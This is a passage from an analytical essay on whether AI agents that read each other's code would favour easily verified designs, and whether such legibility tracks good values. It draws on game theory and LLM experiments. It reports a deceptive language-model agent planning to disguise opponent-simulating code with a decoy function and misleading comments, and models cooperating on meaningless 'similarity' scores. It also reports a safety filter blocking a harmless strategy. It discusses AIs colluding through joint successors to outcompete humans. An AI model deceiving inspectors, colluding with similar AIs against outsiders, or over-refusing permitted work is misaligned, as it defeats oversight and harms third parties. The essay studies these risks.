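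### Illustration (b): when inspection has a price

Now suppose that inspection is perfect but lowers the inspector's payoff by *c*, and that a share *x* of the population defects. An inspector cooperates only with cooperators, so it earns 2(1 − *x*) − *c*. An agent that cooperates without inspecting loses 1 to each defector, so it earns 2(1 − *x*) − *x*. Inspecting is better only if *x* is greater than *c*, so if *c* is 0.1, it is better only while more than 10% of agents defect.

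Inspectors drive out defectors, which removes the advantage of inspecting. Once few defectors are left, blind cooperators do better because they are just as safe without the effort of inspection. They multiply until defectors can thrive again. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, CooperateBot could live alongside DUPOC indefinitely because DUPOC faced no penalty for searching for proofs. Any penalty, however small, would give CooperateBot the advantage in a population without defectors, and its share would rise past two thirds, the point at which DefectBot can invade.

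If each check lowers the inspector's payoff by *c*, all three types earn the same when a share *c* of the population are defectors, one third are inspectors and the rest are blind cooperators. With *c* = 0.1, the shares are 10%, 33% and 57%, and everyone earns 1.7. This is 0.3 less than under full cooperation, which exceeds the 0.1 lost to a check because defectors also reduce everyone's earnings.

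Under replicator dynamics this balance is unstable. Any small disturbance grows into wider swings, until defectors surge when too few inspectors are left to stop them. Everybody then defects, and a few new inspectors can't change that, since checking lowers their payoff and they find hardly anyone to cooperate with. At an inspection cost of 0.1, inspectors can recover in a population of defectors only if their share exceeds 5%. Real populations might escape universal defection if people kept introducing new inspectors or if agents could decide case by case whether to check. Even so, costly inspection makes the cooperation in the simulations look much less secure.

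### Models in which agents pay to detect character

Economists and biologists studied this problem in people and animals long before anyone applied it to software. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) proposed that a conscience can benefit its owner if others can see it. A blush may expose a lie, but people known to blush attract partners in situations that require trust. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarizes the argument in Frank's 1988 book that emotions act as commitments. Guilt, for example, stops people from cheating when they would gain by it.

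In the formal model, members of a population play a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma and show outward signs of whether they are honest. Detecting character takes effort, and the result resembles illustration (b). Frank explains in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* that if every defector were born with a letter D on the forehead, defectors could deal only with each other and would die out. As detection takes more effort, the share of defectors rises. In the illustration, the two types are equal at the balance point.

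*The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) describes a well-known weakness of Frank's model, which includes cooperators with the honest marker and defectors with the dishonest one, but no defectors with the honest marker. If such defectors can arise, they exploit the cooperators' trust and drive the cooperators to extinction. Biologists call this the green-beard problem, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers both a green beard and a tendency to help others with green beards. A mutant that keeps the beard but stops helping does better than both the helpers and those without the beard.

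Koliofotis defends Frank's wider theory by arguing that an emotion causes both the honest behaviour and its visible sign, so evolution can't easily remove one and keep the other. However, the study *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* reports, as its title indicates, that people can't read such signs.

Software may satisfy Koliofotis's condition better than people do. An inspector that proves something about the code an agent runs is examining the cause of the agent's behaviour, so a defector can't pass the check. Brand names, identity badges and certificates are more like green beards, since an agent might acquire them and then defect. Selection for legibility based on these signals could favour agents that only look trustworthy.

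Frank's agents differ in honesty, but the ability to detect it doesn't evolve. Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, let both evolve, which makes their model the closest published match to illustration (b). If the first player doesn't trust the second, both get a modest payoff *s*. If the first player does, the second can either reward that trust, so that both get a larger payoff *r*, or exploit it, taking 1 and leaving the first with nothing. Only some players are trustworthy by character. Some players give up *C* of their payoff to recognize their partner's character perfectly, while the others know only how common trustworthy players are.

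For example, let *s* be 0.4, *r* be 0.8 and *C* be 0.05. Uninformed players trust everyone if more than half the population is trustworthy and otherwise trust no one. Güth and colleagues' formulas imply that informed players do better only when between 25% and 75% of the population is trustworthy. They rarely find anyone worth trusting below that range or anyone worth avoiding above it. The upper limit corresponds to the point in illustration (b) at which players stop inspecting, and the lower limit to the trap in which a few inspectors can't spread among defectors.

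When most players are trustworthy, trustworthiness continues to spread only if enough players are informed, more than a third in this example. The shares of trustworthy and informed players therefore cycle around 75% and one third, respectively, without settling there. Güth and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which players decided strategically whether to buy information and the population did converge. For AI agents, this suggests that inspection may be more stable if agents decide when to inspect than if it is a fixed part of their design.

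The effort needed to check an agent may depend on how common each type is in the population. Güth, Kliemt and Napel (2006), in *Population-Dependent Costs of Detecting Trustworthiness*, consider a population in which people talk about whichever type is rare, which makes that type easier to detect. If this held for AI agents, rare defectors would attract attention, and inspection wouldn't lapse as quickly as in illustration (b). Specialists could also do the checking. Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, conclude that good conduct survives in large online markets only if others can detect trustworthiness, and that an organization could therefore charge for keeping records of how participants behave.

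Harris (2018), in *Preferences and Cooperation*, models reciprocators, who like to cooperate with those who cooperate in return, and materialists, who prefer to free-ride. Reciprocity spreads if players can see each other's preferences without giving up any payoff. When inspection does reduce their payoff, Harris finds, like Güth and colleagues, that players inspect only when reciprocators are neither rare nor very common. If cooperation brings only a modest benefit, or if reciprocators value it very strongly, reciprocity can't spread from a small initial share of the population, even when inspection reduces payoffs by almost nothing.

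This happens because reciprocators value cooperation above its material benefit, so they give up more payoff to get information than it earns them. In these cases, reciprocity does better when getting information requires a larger sacrifice, since this discourages reciprocators from acquiring it when they are still too rare to gain from it. An AI agent that insisted on verification no matter how much it had to give up would have the same handicap. The agents described in Premise 1 cooperate only after a check, and they may lose to less careful agents before they are common enough to benefit from each other.

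McNamara, Stephens and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, found that when individuals can monitor how cooperative others are, at some loss of fitness, selection can maintain lasting differences in trustworthiness. These differences make it worthwhile for some individuals to keep monitoring. Cooperation can therefore persist alongside defectors, and agents that never inspect needn't take over.

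In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) studied how reciprocators compete with one another, rather than how cooperators compete with defectors. The paper built on work by the economists Sethi and Somanathan, who had found that many kinds of reciprocal strategy can survive evolution but conjectured that fewer would survive in competition with one another. The same question arises for DUPOC. It can coexist with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot because all three earn exactly the same, and a small payoff penalty or a difference in capability would break the tie.

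### Trust as a way to save on monitoring

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can also lose less of their payoff to checking. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring. The paper's trusting strategy begins as tit for tat and checks its partner's action in every round, which lowers its own payoff. Once it has seen enough cooperation, it cooperates by default and checks only occasionally. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to checking every round. A hostile strategy exploits this by cooperating until it is trusted and then always defecting.

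Occasional checks can make that betrayal unprofitable. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round, successful cheating is worth 1.5, and the trusting agent checks one round in four. The cheater lasts about four rounds on average and gains 6 in total, after which it earns nothing. If the two would otherwise have cooperated for another 20 rounds, the cheater would have earned about 20 by cooperating. Betrayal yields more than cooperation only when the relationship is nearly over or checks are very rare.

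Perret and colleagues modelled these strategies in a finite population, where agents tend to copy others that earn more but sometimes copy worse ones by chance. The trusting strategy evolved in a wide range of games. When monitoring was costly, it increased cooperation most where the temptation to defect was strong, and least where cooperating is already the best response to a cooperator. But it helped even there if agents sometimes defected by mistake, because a trusting agent overlooks errors in rounds that it doesn't check. Two tit-for-tat players stop cooperating after a single error. An earlier model, *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), also supports the theory that people use trust as a shortcut to simplify their dealings.

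This result is more hopeful than illustration (b), since agents can keep cooperating without checking each other every time. But it weakens the case for selection for legibility. The trusting strategy checks what its partner has done without needing to know how the partner works, so an opaque agent with a good record earns as much trust as a legible one. Where agents deal with each other repeatedly, the opaque laptop seller could win customers by delivering good laptops. Legibility matters more for one-off deals, new entrants and agents whose models change too often for their record to predict much about their behaviour.

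### Whether legibility itself evolves in any of these models

Legibility doesn't evolve as a separate trait in any of these models. In the model of Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, trustworthiness and the ability to detect it both evolve, but all agents are equally easy to read, and inspecting any of them reduces the inspector's payoff by the same amount. In the models of Harris and Perret and colleagues, the payoff lost by checking also doesn't depend on whom an agent checks. Frank's model comes closest, because its agents inherit the visible signs of their character. But these signs indicate an agent's type, and no honest agent can evolve to be easier to read than another by giving up some of its other abilities.

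Combining the two illustrations suggests roughly what such a model might show. In illustration (a), the legible design could lose up to 0.8 of output without falling behind, because every partner insisted on a check. If only a third of partners inspect, as at the balance point in illustration (b), and the other cooperators trust everyone, it can lose only about 0.27. If nobody inspects, any loss puts it behind. A population can therefore stop rewarding legibility because cooperation has become so common that hardly anyone checks.

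Legible designs could slow this process if they also made checks easier. At the balance point, halving the payoff lost to each check halves the share of defectors but leaves the share of inspectors at one third, so legibility is still rewarded for as long as the balance lasts. However, the direct benefit of easier checks goes to the inspector. The inspected agent gains only if its partners respond by cooperating with it more often, for instance by choosing to deal with agents they can check easily. None of the models includes that choice.

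## Whether being easy to verify goes with having good values

In the evolutionary models, agents gain by being trustworthy towards their partners, and their other aims don't affect their earnings. If legible designs spread, the effect on everyone else depends on whether agents that are easy to verify also tend to have good aims. The evidence on this consists of arguments, most of which come from philosophy and economics and were first made about people.

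### What a successful check establishes

A check could establish that an agent will cooperate with the checker, that it keeps its commitments to everyone, or that its aims are good. DUPOC's test establishes only that the opponent will cooperate with DUPOC in the game they are playing.

Two agents can therefore pass each other's checks and harm a third party together. Suppose two sellers' agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, where cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the other seller. If both are DUPOCs with large budgets, each proves that the other will keep its price high, and each earns 2 instead of the 0 it would earn in a price war. Their customers might lose 5 in total. Neither the sellers' payoffs nor the proof includes that loss. The proof would be the same if the agents were cooperating to deliver vaccines.

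Passing DUPOC's test doesn't show that an agent treats its other partners well, either. DUPOC passes when a copy of itself applies the test, but it defects against the tangled program that always cooperates. An inspector can show that an agent keeps its commitments to everyone only with a proof that covers every partner and every contract of a given kind. A short rule for honouring contracts, like the paperclip maximizer's, can make such a proof possible.

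Checking that an agent's aims are good is harder still, because the inspector first needs to define good aims. DUPOC can search for a proof of "this opponent cooperates with me" because that sentence has an exact meaning in terms of what a program does. Nobody has an equally exact definition of good aims. Even "honesty" is ambiguous, since some people take it to mean never lying and others speaking authentically or admitting what one doesn't know. An inspector could instead check for something it can define, such as a goal from an approved list, but agents would then pass for having listed goals, whether or not those goals were good.

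### Simple aims and complicated ones

Human values seem complicated. People care about pleasure, beauty, leisure, preventing suffering, protecting the weak and many other things, and how much each matters depends on the situation. But an aim such as computing as many digits of pi as possible can be stated in one line. If good aims are nearly as complicated as human ones, an agent that has them will be harder to describe and check than one that only aims to compute digits of pi.

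This reasoning underlies Dai's claim that AIs with simple values would find it easier to build joint successors. The AI alignment researcher paulfchristiano (2019) credits Dai with the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* and works out how it could matter. Suppose AIs with aims that people would reject control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If humans can copy any strategy these AIs use to gain influence, 99 groups of humans, each with as many resources as the AIs, should end up with 99% of the influence. The strategy-stealing assumption is that humans can always copy these strategies.

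The assumption fails if a strategy works only for agents with simple aims. AIs that can write down what they want could agree on an exact compromise and pursue it together very efficiently. Humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, so they might not be able to form 99 coalitions that work as well.

paulfchristiano doesn't expect this to be a big problem, because people who can't state their aims can still share resources. They can divide what they produce and decide later what to do with it, give each other votes over certain uses, or hold a lottery for control. A lottery suits some aims better than others, though. Suppose two groups with 50 units each draw lots, and the winner gets 99 units and the loser gets 1. A group whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources doesn't mind, since it expects 50 units on average either way. But if each doubling of resources adds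 the same amount of satisfaction, the lottery is worth only about as much to the group as 10 units for certain. Many human aims, such as living comfortably, are probably closer to this second kind.

How much an agent must check of its partner's aims depends on what they are doing together. In the laptop deal, the buyer needs to know only that the seller will deliver. If two AIs merge by building a joint successor to act for both, each must check that the successor will pursue both AIs' aims. Complicated aims are a handicap in that case, so Dai's argument is much stronger for mergers than for ordinary trade.

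Agents whose good aims lead them to make exceptions to their contracts still have trouble trading. A seller with good aims might promise its last generator to a shop and then send it to a hospital during a blackout. A seller that always follows its contracts is easier to verify, because the simple description "always delivers" doesn't fit the better seller. Some inspectors could tolerate rare exceptions, like the agents described by Critch and colleagues that require cooperation only with a certain probability. But they would still have to establish that the exceptions are rare, which is hard if the exceptions depend on moral judgement.

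An inspector as capable as the agent it inspects can probably understand complicated aims as well as that agent does. But complicated aims still take more work to verify than simple ones, because a longer description has more places to hide a harmful clause and the inspector must check them all. Equal ability therefore reduces the disadvantage of having complicated aims but doesn't remove it.

A more serious weakness of the argument is that bad aims can be complicated too. Someone who wants revenge, status and the approval of a few particular people has aims about as intricate as a generous person's. If all the designs in a market learned their aims from human writing, good aims may be no harder to describe than bad ones, and a preference for simplicity wouldn't favour either. The argument works best if good agents compete with agents that have a simple aim, such as a paperclip maximizer.

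### Whether audits favour simple principles

In a 2025 forum exchange about whose values a powerful AI should serve, one participant argued that the AI's instructions are the natural thing to audit, and that this strongly favours simple principles. Governments that each want to be sure nobody has slipped in a clause for their own benefit will prefer one page of instructions to a thousand. The participant also expected AIs that helped with the bargaining to favour focal points, options that each party expects the others to settle on.

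However, the simple principle discussed was to count everybody's values equally, which many people would call good. Pressure for simplicity can therefore favour good aims, at least when the alternative is a complicated text full of special privileges.

Others in the exchange doubted that the principle would win. One pointed out that countries rarely hold referendums and don't hold them on whether to use nuclear weapons. Another argued that governments gave ordinary people a say because their labour was too valuable to waste. If that is right, a simple and fair principle may last only while the people it protects have something to offer.

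Much of this pressure comes from human auditors with limited time, and AI auditors could cope with far longer instructions. Focal points would still matter to them, because parties can understand every option perfectly and still disagree about which to choose. An audit of instructions, whatever their length, also shows only what the developers told the AI to do, and a trained network may do something else.

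### How having to justify decisions changes them

Scrutiny may also make good agents worse. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in 2002 that people who have to make everything public will invent reasons to give the public. Another philosopher, Nguyen, develops this criticism in *Transparency is Surveillance* and thinks the damage can go further and change what people do.

The argument is that many of an expert's real reasons aren't available to outsiders. A skilled paediatrician can see at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention, but this judgement comes from long experience and is hard to put into an explicit argument. Requiring experts to justify their actions to outsiders therefore pressures them to act on reasons that outsiders can follow.

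If oversight is lax, experts may give false reasons for what they would have done anyway. If overseers can check the reasons, experts have to avoid actions that they can't justify in public. In the worst case, they adopt the public standard as their own goal. Nguyen takes an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied the US State Department's ratings of how well countries fight sex trafficking. The ratings count arrests and convictions. A country that reduces trafficking by reducing poverty has fewer traffickers to convict, so it looks less successful in the ratings.

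Selection could have a similar effect on AI agents even if no individual agent changed its behaviour. If partners accept only reasons they can follow, designs that act on such reasons do better than designs that act well for reasons they can't express. Nguyen observes that non-experts find it very hard to tell corruption from the pursuit of some subtle good, so an inspector without the relevant expertise would turn away both kinds of agent.

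This could still happen if the inspector were as able as the agent. Nguyen argues that overseers may lack the expertise to judge, and that they may also lack the time. Equal ability removes the first difficulty, and Nguyen treats transparency towards fellow experts as less intrusive than transparency towards the public, but the shortage of time remains. A scientist who becomes a chief executive may be able to evaluate the company's research and still fall back on simple measures, and an AI agent that has to check thousands of partners a day could do the same.

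Unspoken skill is also less of an obstacle to checking software. A paediatrician can't give others an intuition to test, but a neural network's owner can let partners simulate the network. Nguyen's argument therefore applies most clearly to checks that require an explanation or a proof. Checks on results give experts more freedom, as Nguyen acknowledges, but somebody still has to decide which results count, and that decision may require expertise.

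### Effort goes where others can measure it

Economists have found a related distortion that doesn't depend on the overseer being ignorant or rushed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants a worker to do several things, some of which are hard to measure. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

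In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks, and the employer sees only noisy signals of what the worker has done. Pay is a fixed sum plus rewards based on the signals. The main results assume that the worker's burden depends only on total effort, so a higher reward for one task draws effort away from the others. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure one task well.

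The builder of an AI agent faces a similar choice about where to put effort. Suppose a builder has 100 days to split between making delivery provable and teaching the agent to avoid harming outsiders. If each day spent on delivery raises the chance of passing a check by half a percentage point, and passing is worth 2 units as before, each of those days adds 0.01 units per encounter. A day spent teaching the agent to avoid harming outsiders adds nothing that a partner can see. A builder who still spends 40 days on it gives up 0.4 units per encounter and falls behind competitors who spend all 100 days on delivery.

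This argument holds almost as well when the inspector is as able as the agent. The employer in the model already knows how the worker will respond to any contract, and the distortion arises because some of the work can't be measured reliably. A better inspector helps only if it can measure more and wants to. A buyer who cares only about delivery has no reason to look for harm to outsiders, even if that harm would be easy to find.

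paulfchristiano raises a similar worry about institutions. If large groups of people are much more effective when they pursue goals that resemble short-term metrics, society might end up optimizing for those goals. He considers institutions a smaller problem than AI, because at present they are much weaker than the people who make them up.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a remedy: put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that only the first job needs strong rewards. AI builders could do something similar by letting a short, legible program carry out contracts while a more complicated system decides which contracts to seek. Partners would have to verify only the short program. Carlsmith's talk describes a comparable division of labour, in which highly competitive AIs gather resources and people decide separately how to use them.

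If this works, complicated values don't have to make an agent a bad trading partner. But the guarantee holds only if the complicated system can't override the short program. In the blackout, that would mean the generator goes to the shop.

### Reasons to expect good agents to be easier to verify

Honest agents have less to hide and no false story to keep consistent, so they can accept an inspection that would expose a dishonest agent. If most honest agents do accept, partners can reasonably suspect those that refuse. Nguyen agrees that transparency exposes corruption and bias, and considers it most justified when the people under scrutiny are likely to be corrupt and their overseers are careful and well-intentioned.

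Good agents can also have sound reasons to refuse inspection, such as keeping a price limit private. Some inspectors are hostile. Nguyen gives the example of a publicly funded LGBTQ support programme that has to answer to a public that dislikes it. Where hostile inspectors are common, a refusal is only weak evidence of bad intentions.

Moral rules may be an advantage if partners insist on verification, because an agent that provably never lies will find partners more easily than one that lies whenever lying benefits it. This could offset the disadvantage Carlsmith suggests, that good agents could lose to a paperclip maximizer because it is willing to lie, cheat and steal and they aren't. A strict rule is also easier to check than a judgement about consequences. Verification therefore helps agents whose goodness consists largely of keeping such rules more than it helps the seller that would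 send the generator to the hospital.

Agents that would exploit DUPOC fail its test, but the test doesn't protect other agents. PrudentBot exploits even the most generous agents, those that cooperate with everyone.

Millidge argued more broadly in a December 2025 keynote that competition itself can produce good values. In this account, kindness and loyalty evolved because people who band together are far stronger than people who fight one another. Rules against stealing and killing are shortcuts that people adopted and taught to their children, because working out in each case whether a theft would benefit them takes too much thought and mistakes are dangerous. Competing AIs might arrive at similar rules for the same reasons.

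Millidge also lists conditions that could prevent this, and two are especially relevant to agents that inspect each other. If AIs can read each other's minds, cheating may become so difficult that the values people developed to prevent it no longer serve a purpose. And AIs with enough computing power might calculate the best moment to defect in every case instead of following a rule. They could still cooperate nearly all the time. But a partner that can verify what an agent will do next doesn't need that agent to have a good character, so reliable inspection could weaken the selection that Millidge describes.

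Critics of the keynote objected instead that cooperation for advantage, unlike real friendship, ends when the advantage does. They also doubted that cooperation among AIs would include people. Companies guard their reputations and keep agreements with each other, but one critic wrote that a world containing only companies would be dead. Another pointed to how humans, who cooperate well among themselves, have treated other species. Carlsmith responds similarly to the hope that competition rewards niceness, remarking that people aren't nice to the weak.

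In the program game, a check affects an agent's earnings only if the partner can withhold something the agent wants. People with nothing to offer can't withhold anything, and people who can't read the agent's code don't know when they should. Legible cooperation among AIs could therefore spread along with almost any attitude towards such people. Stronger parties could protect these people by refusing to deal with agents that mistreat them, as some shoppers boycott companies over working conditions, but only if the stronger parties already had good values.

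### Whether coordination could remove the disadvantage

Good agents may be harder to verify, at least in mergers and in dealings that call for judgement. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can fix it. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition can destroy things of value. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so they can repair the loss by agreeing on limits. Other losses come from disadvantages built into good values, and agreement doesn't repair those because the competitor doesn't want to change.

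Carlsmith's main example of a built-in disadvantage is competition with "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximizer would agree to ban such waste because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, but locusts wouldn't agree because they value burning resources.

Carlsmith doesn't discuss legibility in this context, so where it belongs has to be inferred. He treats built-in disadvantages as failures of the strategy-stealing assumption, and paulfchristiano lists ease of coordination as one way that assumption can fail. This suggests that a legibility disadvantage is built in. But a failed check also harms the partner, because both sides lose the 2 units they would have earned. Even a partner with terrible aims therefore has a reason to help develop better ways of verifying good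 agents. To that extent the loss is like an arms race, and shared standards or trusted certificates could reduce it. The good agent's legible rivals would have less reason to help, since they gain the business it loses.

Whether a good agent's disadvantage lasts depends on why the agent is hard to verify. If its builders wrote untidy code or lacked the right tools, better engineering can solve the problem. The disadvantage would then be similar to what Carlsmith calls an alignment tax, the extra difficulty of getting an AI to pursue good aims. If good aims need exceptions and judgement that nobody can state briefly, some of the disadvantage will remain even with excellent tools, but only against particular rivals. When an audience member suggested that bad values might have handicaps of their own, Carlsmith agreed that his argument relies on being able to choose which value system good agents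 compete against.

Coordination is also harder for an agent that nobody can verify, because rivals end an arms race by making commitments that the other side can believe. Good agents that are hard to read could therefore be left out of agreements that would prevent other kinds of waste, including some they would have been glad to join.

Carlsmith considers limiting competition itself when agreement can't repair a disadvantage, for example by banning the creation of agents with locust-like values. He thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of this, but it frightens him because the power to enforce such limits could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Enforcers of a ban would also need to find out what agents ultimately want. They couldn't learn this from a test like DUPOC's, since an agent with forbidden aims might cooperate with them as long as it had something to gain.

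## Experiments with language models that read each other's programs

DUPOC can act only on what it can prove, and programmers who tried other ways of inspecting code had little success. Glass recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three played at random without using it. Language models can read code without proving anything, much as a human programmer does. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether agents act on what they read (premise 1) and whether some designs are easier to read than others (premise 2).

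### Predicting what a program will do

Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner measured how well language models read code in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They showed twelve models 239 programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against the same partner. Each model had to say whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The programs came from a public library and averaged 76 lines. The researchers ran the programs to find the correct answers.

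The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted correctly up to 88% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped weaker models a lot. It raised Mistral Small's accuracy from 40%, which is below chance, to 80%. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

The models also saw a scrambled version of each program, with the comments removed and the names replaced by meaningless strings. Scrambling leaves a program's behaviour unchanged but gives the reader fewer clues. The table shows some of the results when models reasoned step by step.

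| Model | Original code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Strong readers lost little or no accuracy, while weaker ones lost around ten percentage points. If we use these accuracies as *p* and *q*, the chances of verification in the earlier formula, readable code would be worth about 0.27 units per encounter with GPT-4.1 Nano as the inspector, but only 0.07 with o4-mini. The comparison is rough because accuracy also counts correctly identified defectors. But it suggests that readable code becomes less of an advantage as inspectors improve, and models have improved a lot since these tests.

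The test was easy because nobody had written the programs to mislead a reader, and because a short program is far easier to analyse than a large neural network, even when its names are bad. The best model was still wrong about one time in eight. An agent that relied on such readings would sometimes cooperate with a defector, which DUPOC never does.

### Programs written for a rival to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. In each stage, both copies submitted a Python program, and the two programs played a game. Before writing its next program, each copy could study its opponent's last one and the results so far. Each program also received the text of its opponent's current program and could search it during play.

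One of the games was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and earn a point for each coin they pick up. If a player takes a coin of the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points.

The researchers gave each agent one of three objectives. Payoff-maximizing agents tried to get the highest score and defend it. Cooperative agents also aimed for a high score, but without deceiving or harming their opponent. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent if it helped them, and they were told that the opponent would see their code.

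GPT-4o, acting as a judge, compared each new program with the opponent's previous one. From the second stage onwards, it found a clear link in all but 9.9% of cases, so the agents were responding to their opponents' strategies. Cooperative agents mostly built defences and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. Deceptive agents tried most often to exploit weaknesses and were the only ones that often wrote code meant to mislead, but they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. All three types generally did best against cooperative agents.

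In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent worked out that its opponent always followed a simple rule, and planned to simulate the opponent's next move before choosing its own. The plan also included hiding the simulation behind a decoy function, harmless-sounding names and a comment describing the code as a slightly improved simple rule. The finished program left out the decoy and the comment, so a careful reader could have spotted the simulation. But the plan shows a weakness in selection for legibility, because agents can gain by disguising complicated code if partners prefer code that looks simple.

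The study also measured the programs' complexity in two ways. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, and Halstead effort uses the code's operators and the values they act on to estimate how hard it is to understand. Both measures fell from stage to stage in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game they rose until shortly before the end, because good play required programs to track positions and predict moves.

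Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner attribute the fall in complexity in the Prisoner's Dilemma to the agents discovering that variants of tit for tat, which are short, do well and are hard to exploit. Selection for legibility could also make programs simpler, but these programs searched their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, so they became simpler while other programs were inspecting them less. The models themselves could still read the code between stages, though. The study doesn't test whether simpler programs earned more than complex ones in the same game, which would be needed to support the argument for selection for legibility.

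### Which objectives survive selection

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs to find out which objective would spread. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximizing agents took over the population from every starting mix. The Prisoner's Dilemma had more than one stable outcome, and a population could end up cooperative or deceptive depending on its starting mix.

Open code therefore didn't guarantee that honest agents would win, although Duclaux and colleagues found that transparency led selection to favour more cooperation among logical agents. These results may differ less than they seem to, because deceptive agents could still cooperate much of the time. Reciprocal strategies do well in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the agent's motive.

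This was a competition between instructions given to a single model. All the agents were equally capable and had to show their code, so no design could spread by being more legible. In this experiment, whether good values survived when agents could read each other depended on the game.

Cooperative agents can also do well without reading code. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategies could not see each other's code. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers and no moves were accidentally flipped, cooperation was the most common final outcome in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. With an aggressive majority and a 10% chance of each move flipping, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs. They started as 67% of the population, so selection did little to reduce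 their chances. To measure what inspection adds, researchers would have to run the same agents with the code visible and with it hidden.

### Partners that seem similar

CliqueBot won't cooperate if its partner's code differs from its own by a single comment. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models could write a more tolerant version. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the two programs in each pair independently, with instructions to cooperate if the other program looked similar. Over ten matches of 20 rounds each, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they did so again in 305 of 306 cases.

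The prompt suggested that a program might cooperate with very short code and be cautious about long, complex code. Such a rule would reward legible designs directly, but the idea came from the experimenters. Since the programs met only others written from the same instructions, the test also doesn't show whether they would have refused to cooperate with a defector that had similar code.

Some models cooperate merely because they are told that their partner is similar. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models playing a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and never at 100%.

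Many models reasoned that a similar partner would probably make the same choice. Some treated the score *s* as the probability of a matching choice and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating then earns 2 with probability *s* and −1 otherwise, for an average of 3*s* − 1, while defecting earns 0. An agent that reasons this way should cooperate if *s* is above one third.

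This reasoning makes sense only if the score reflects real similarity. Kundu and colleagues found that it hardly mattered which test the score came from, and that Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Three models cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models judged similarity from a partner's answers and written reasoning, they consistently rated the partner very similar. Like green beards, such signals are easy to acquire. A market of these agents might reward designs for resembling their partners, or only appearing to resemble them, without anyone verifying what the agents will do.

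### Strategies in plain language

In Glass's game, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' written strategies and decides whether the one who controls the money would share it. Nine strategies competed, and the winner, Mirror, shares with any player that would share with it.

When two Mirrors meet, this rule is consistent with both sharing and taking. DUPOC needs Löb's theorem to resolve a similar circularity, but the language model simply chose sharing. Two other models judged the same pairings and agreed with the first on 96% to 98% of them.

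Generous, the easiest cooperative strategy to understand, always shares. It came eighth of nine, ahead only of the strategy that always takes, because four strategies take from it, much as PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators. Inspection can also fail needlessly. In eight rounds, safety filters on Claude Fable 5 blocked a harmless strategy called Chivalry, and another model had to take over. In a real market, these failures might have lost eight deals.

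The game is only a small illustration, because the model carries out strategies that others wrote and has nothing to gain itself. A text also can't misrepresent how its player will behave, because the model bases the player's decisions on that text. When Glass announced an earlier version, a commenter predicted that entrants would end up writing texts to manipulate the model. Glass replied that a person reviews the entries and rejects clear attempts. Agents in an open market may have no one to screen out manipulation.

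### Contracts and mediators

Agents that can't read each other may be able to rely on something else they can read. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supporting cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games. Agents could play repeatedly with the same partner, see a new partner's record, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign a contract. The paper leaves programs that read each other to future work.

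Mediators and contracts are both readable commitments, though. A mediator publishes its plan in advance. For example, it might cooperate for everyone if all players delegate to it, but defect for those who delegated if anyone refuses. Contracts set payments that depend on what the players do. With the payoffs used earlier, suppose a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. The defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and the cooperator's rises from -1 to 1, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

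The table gives average scores over the four games, where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. A model can score above 1 if others pay it through contracts.

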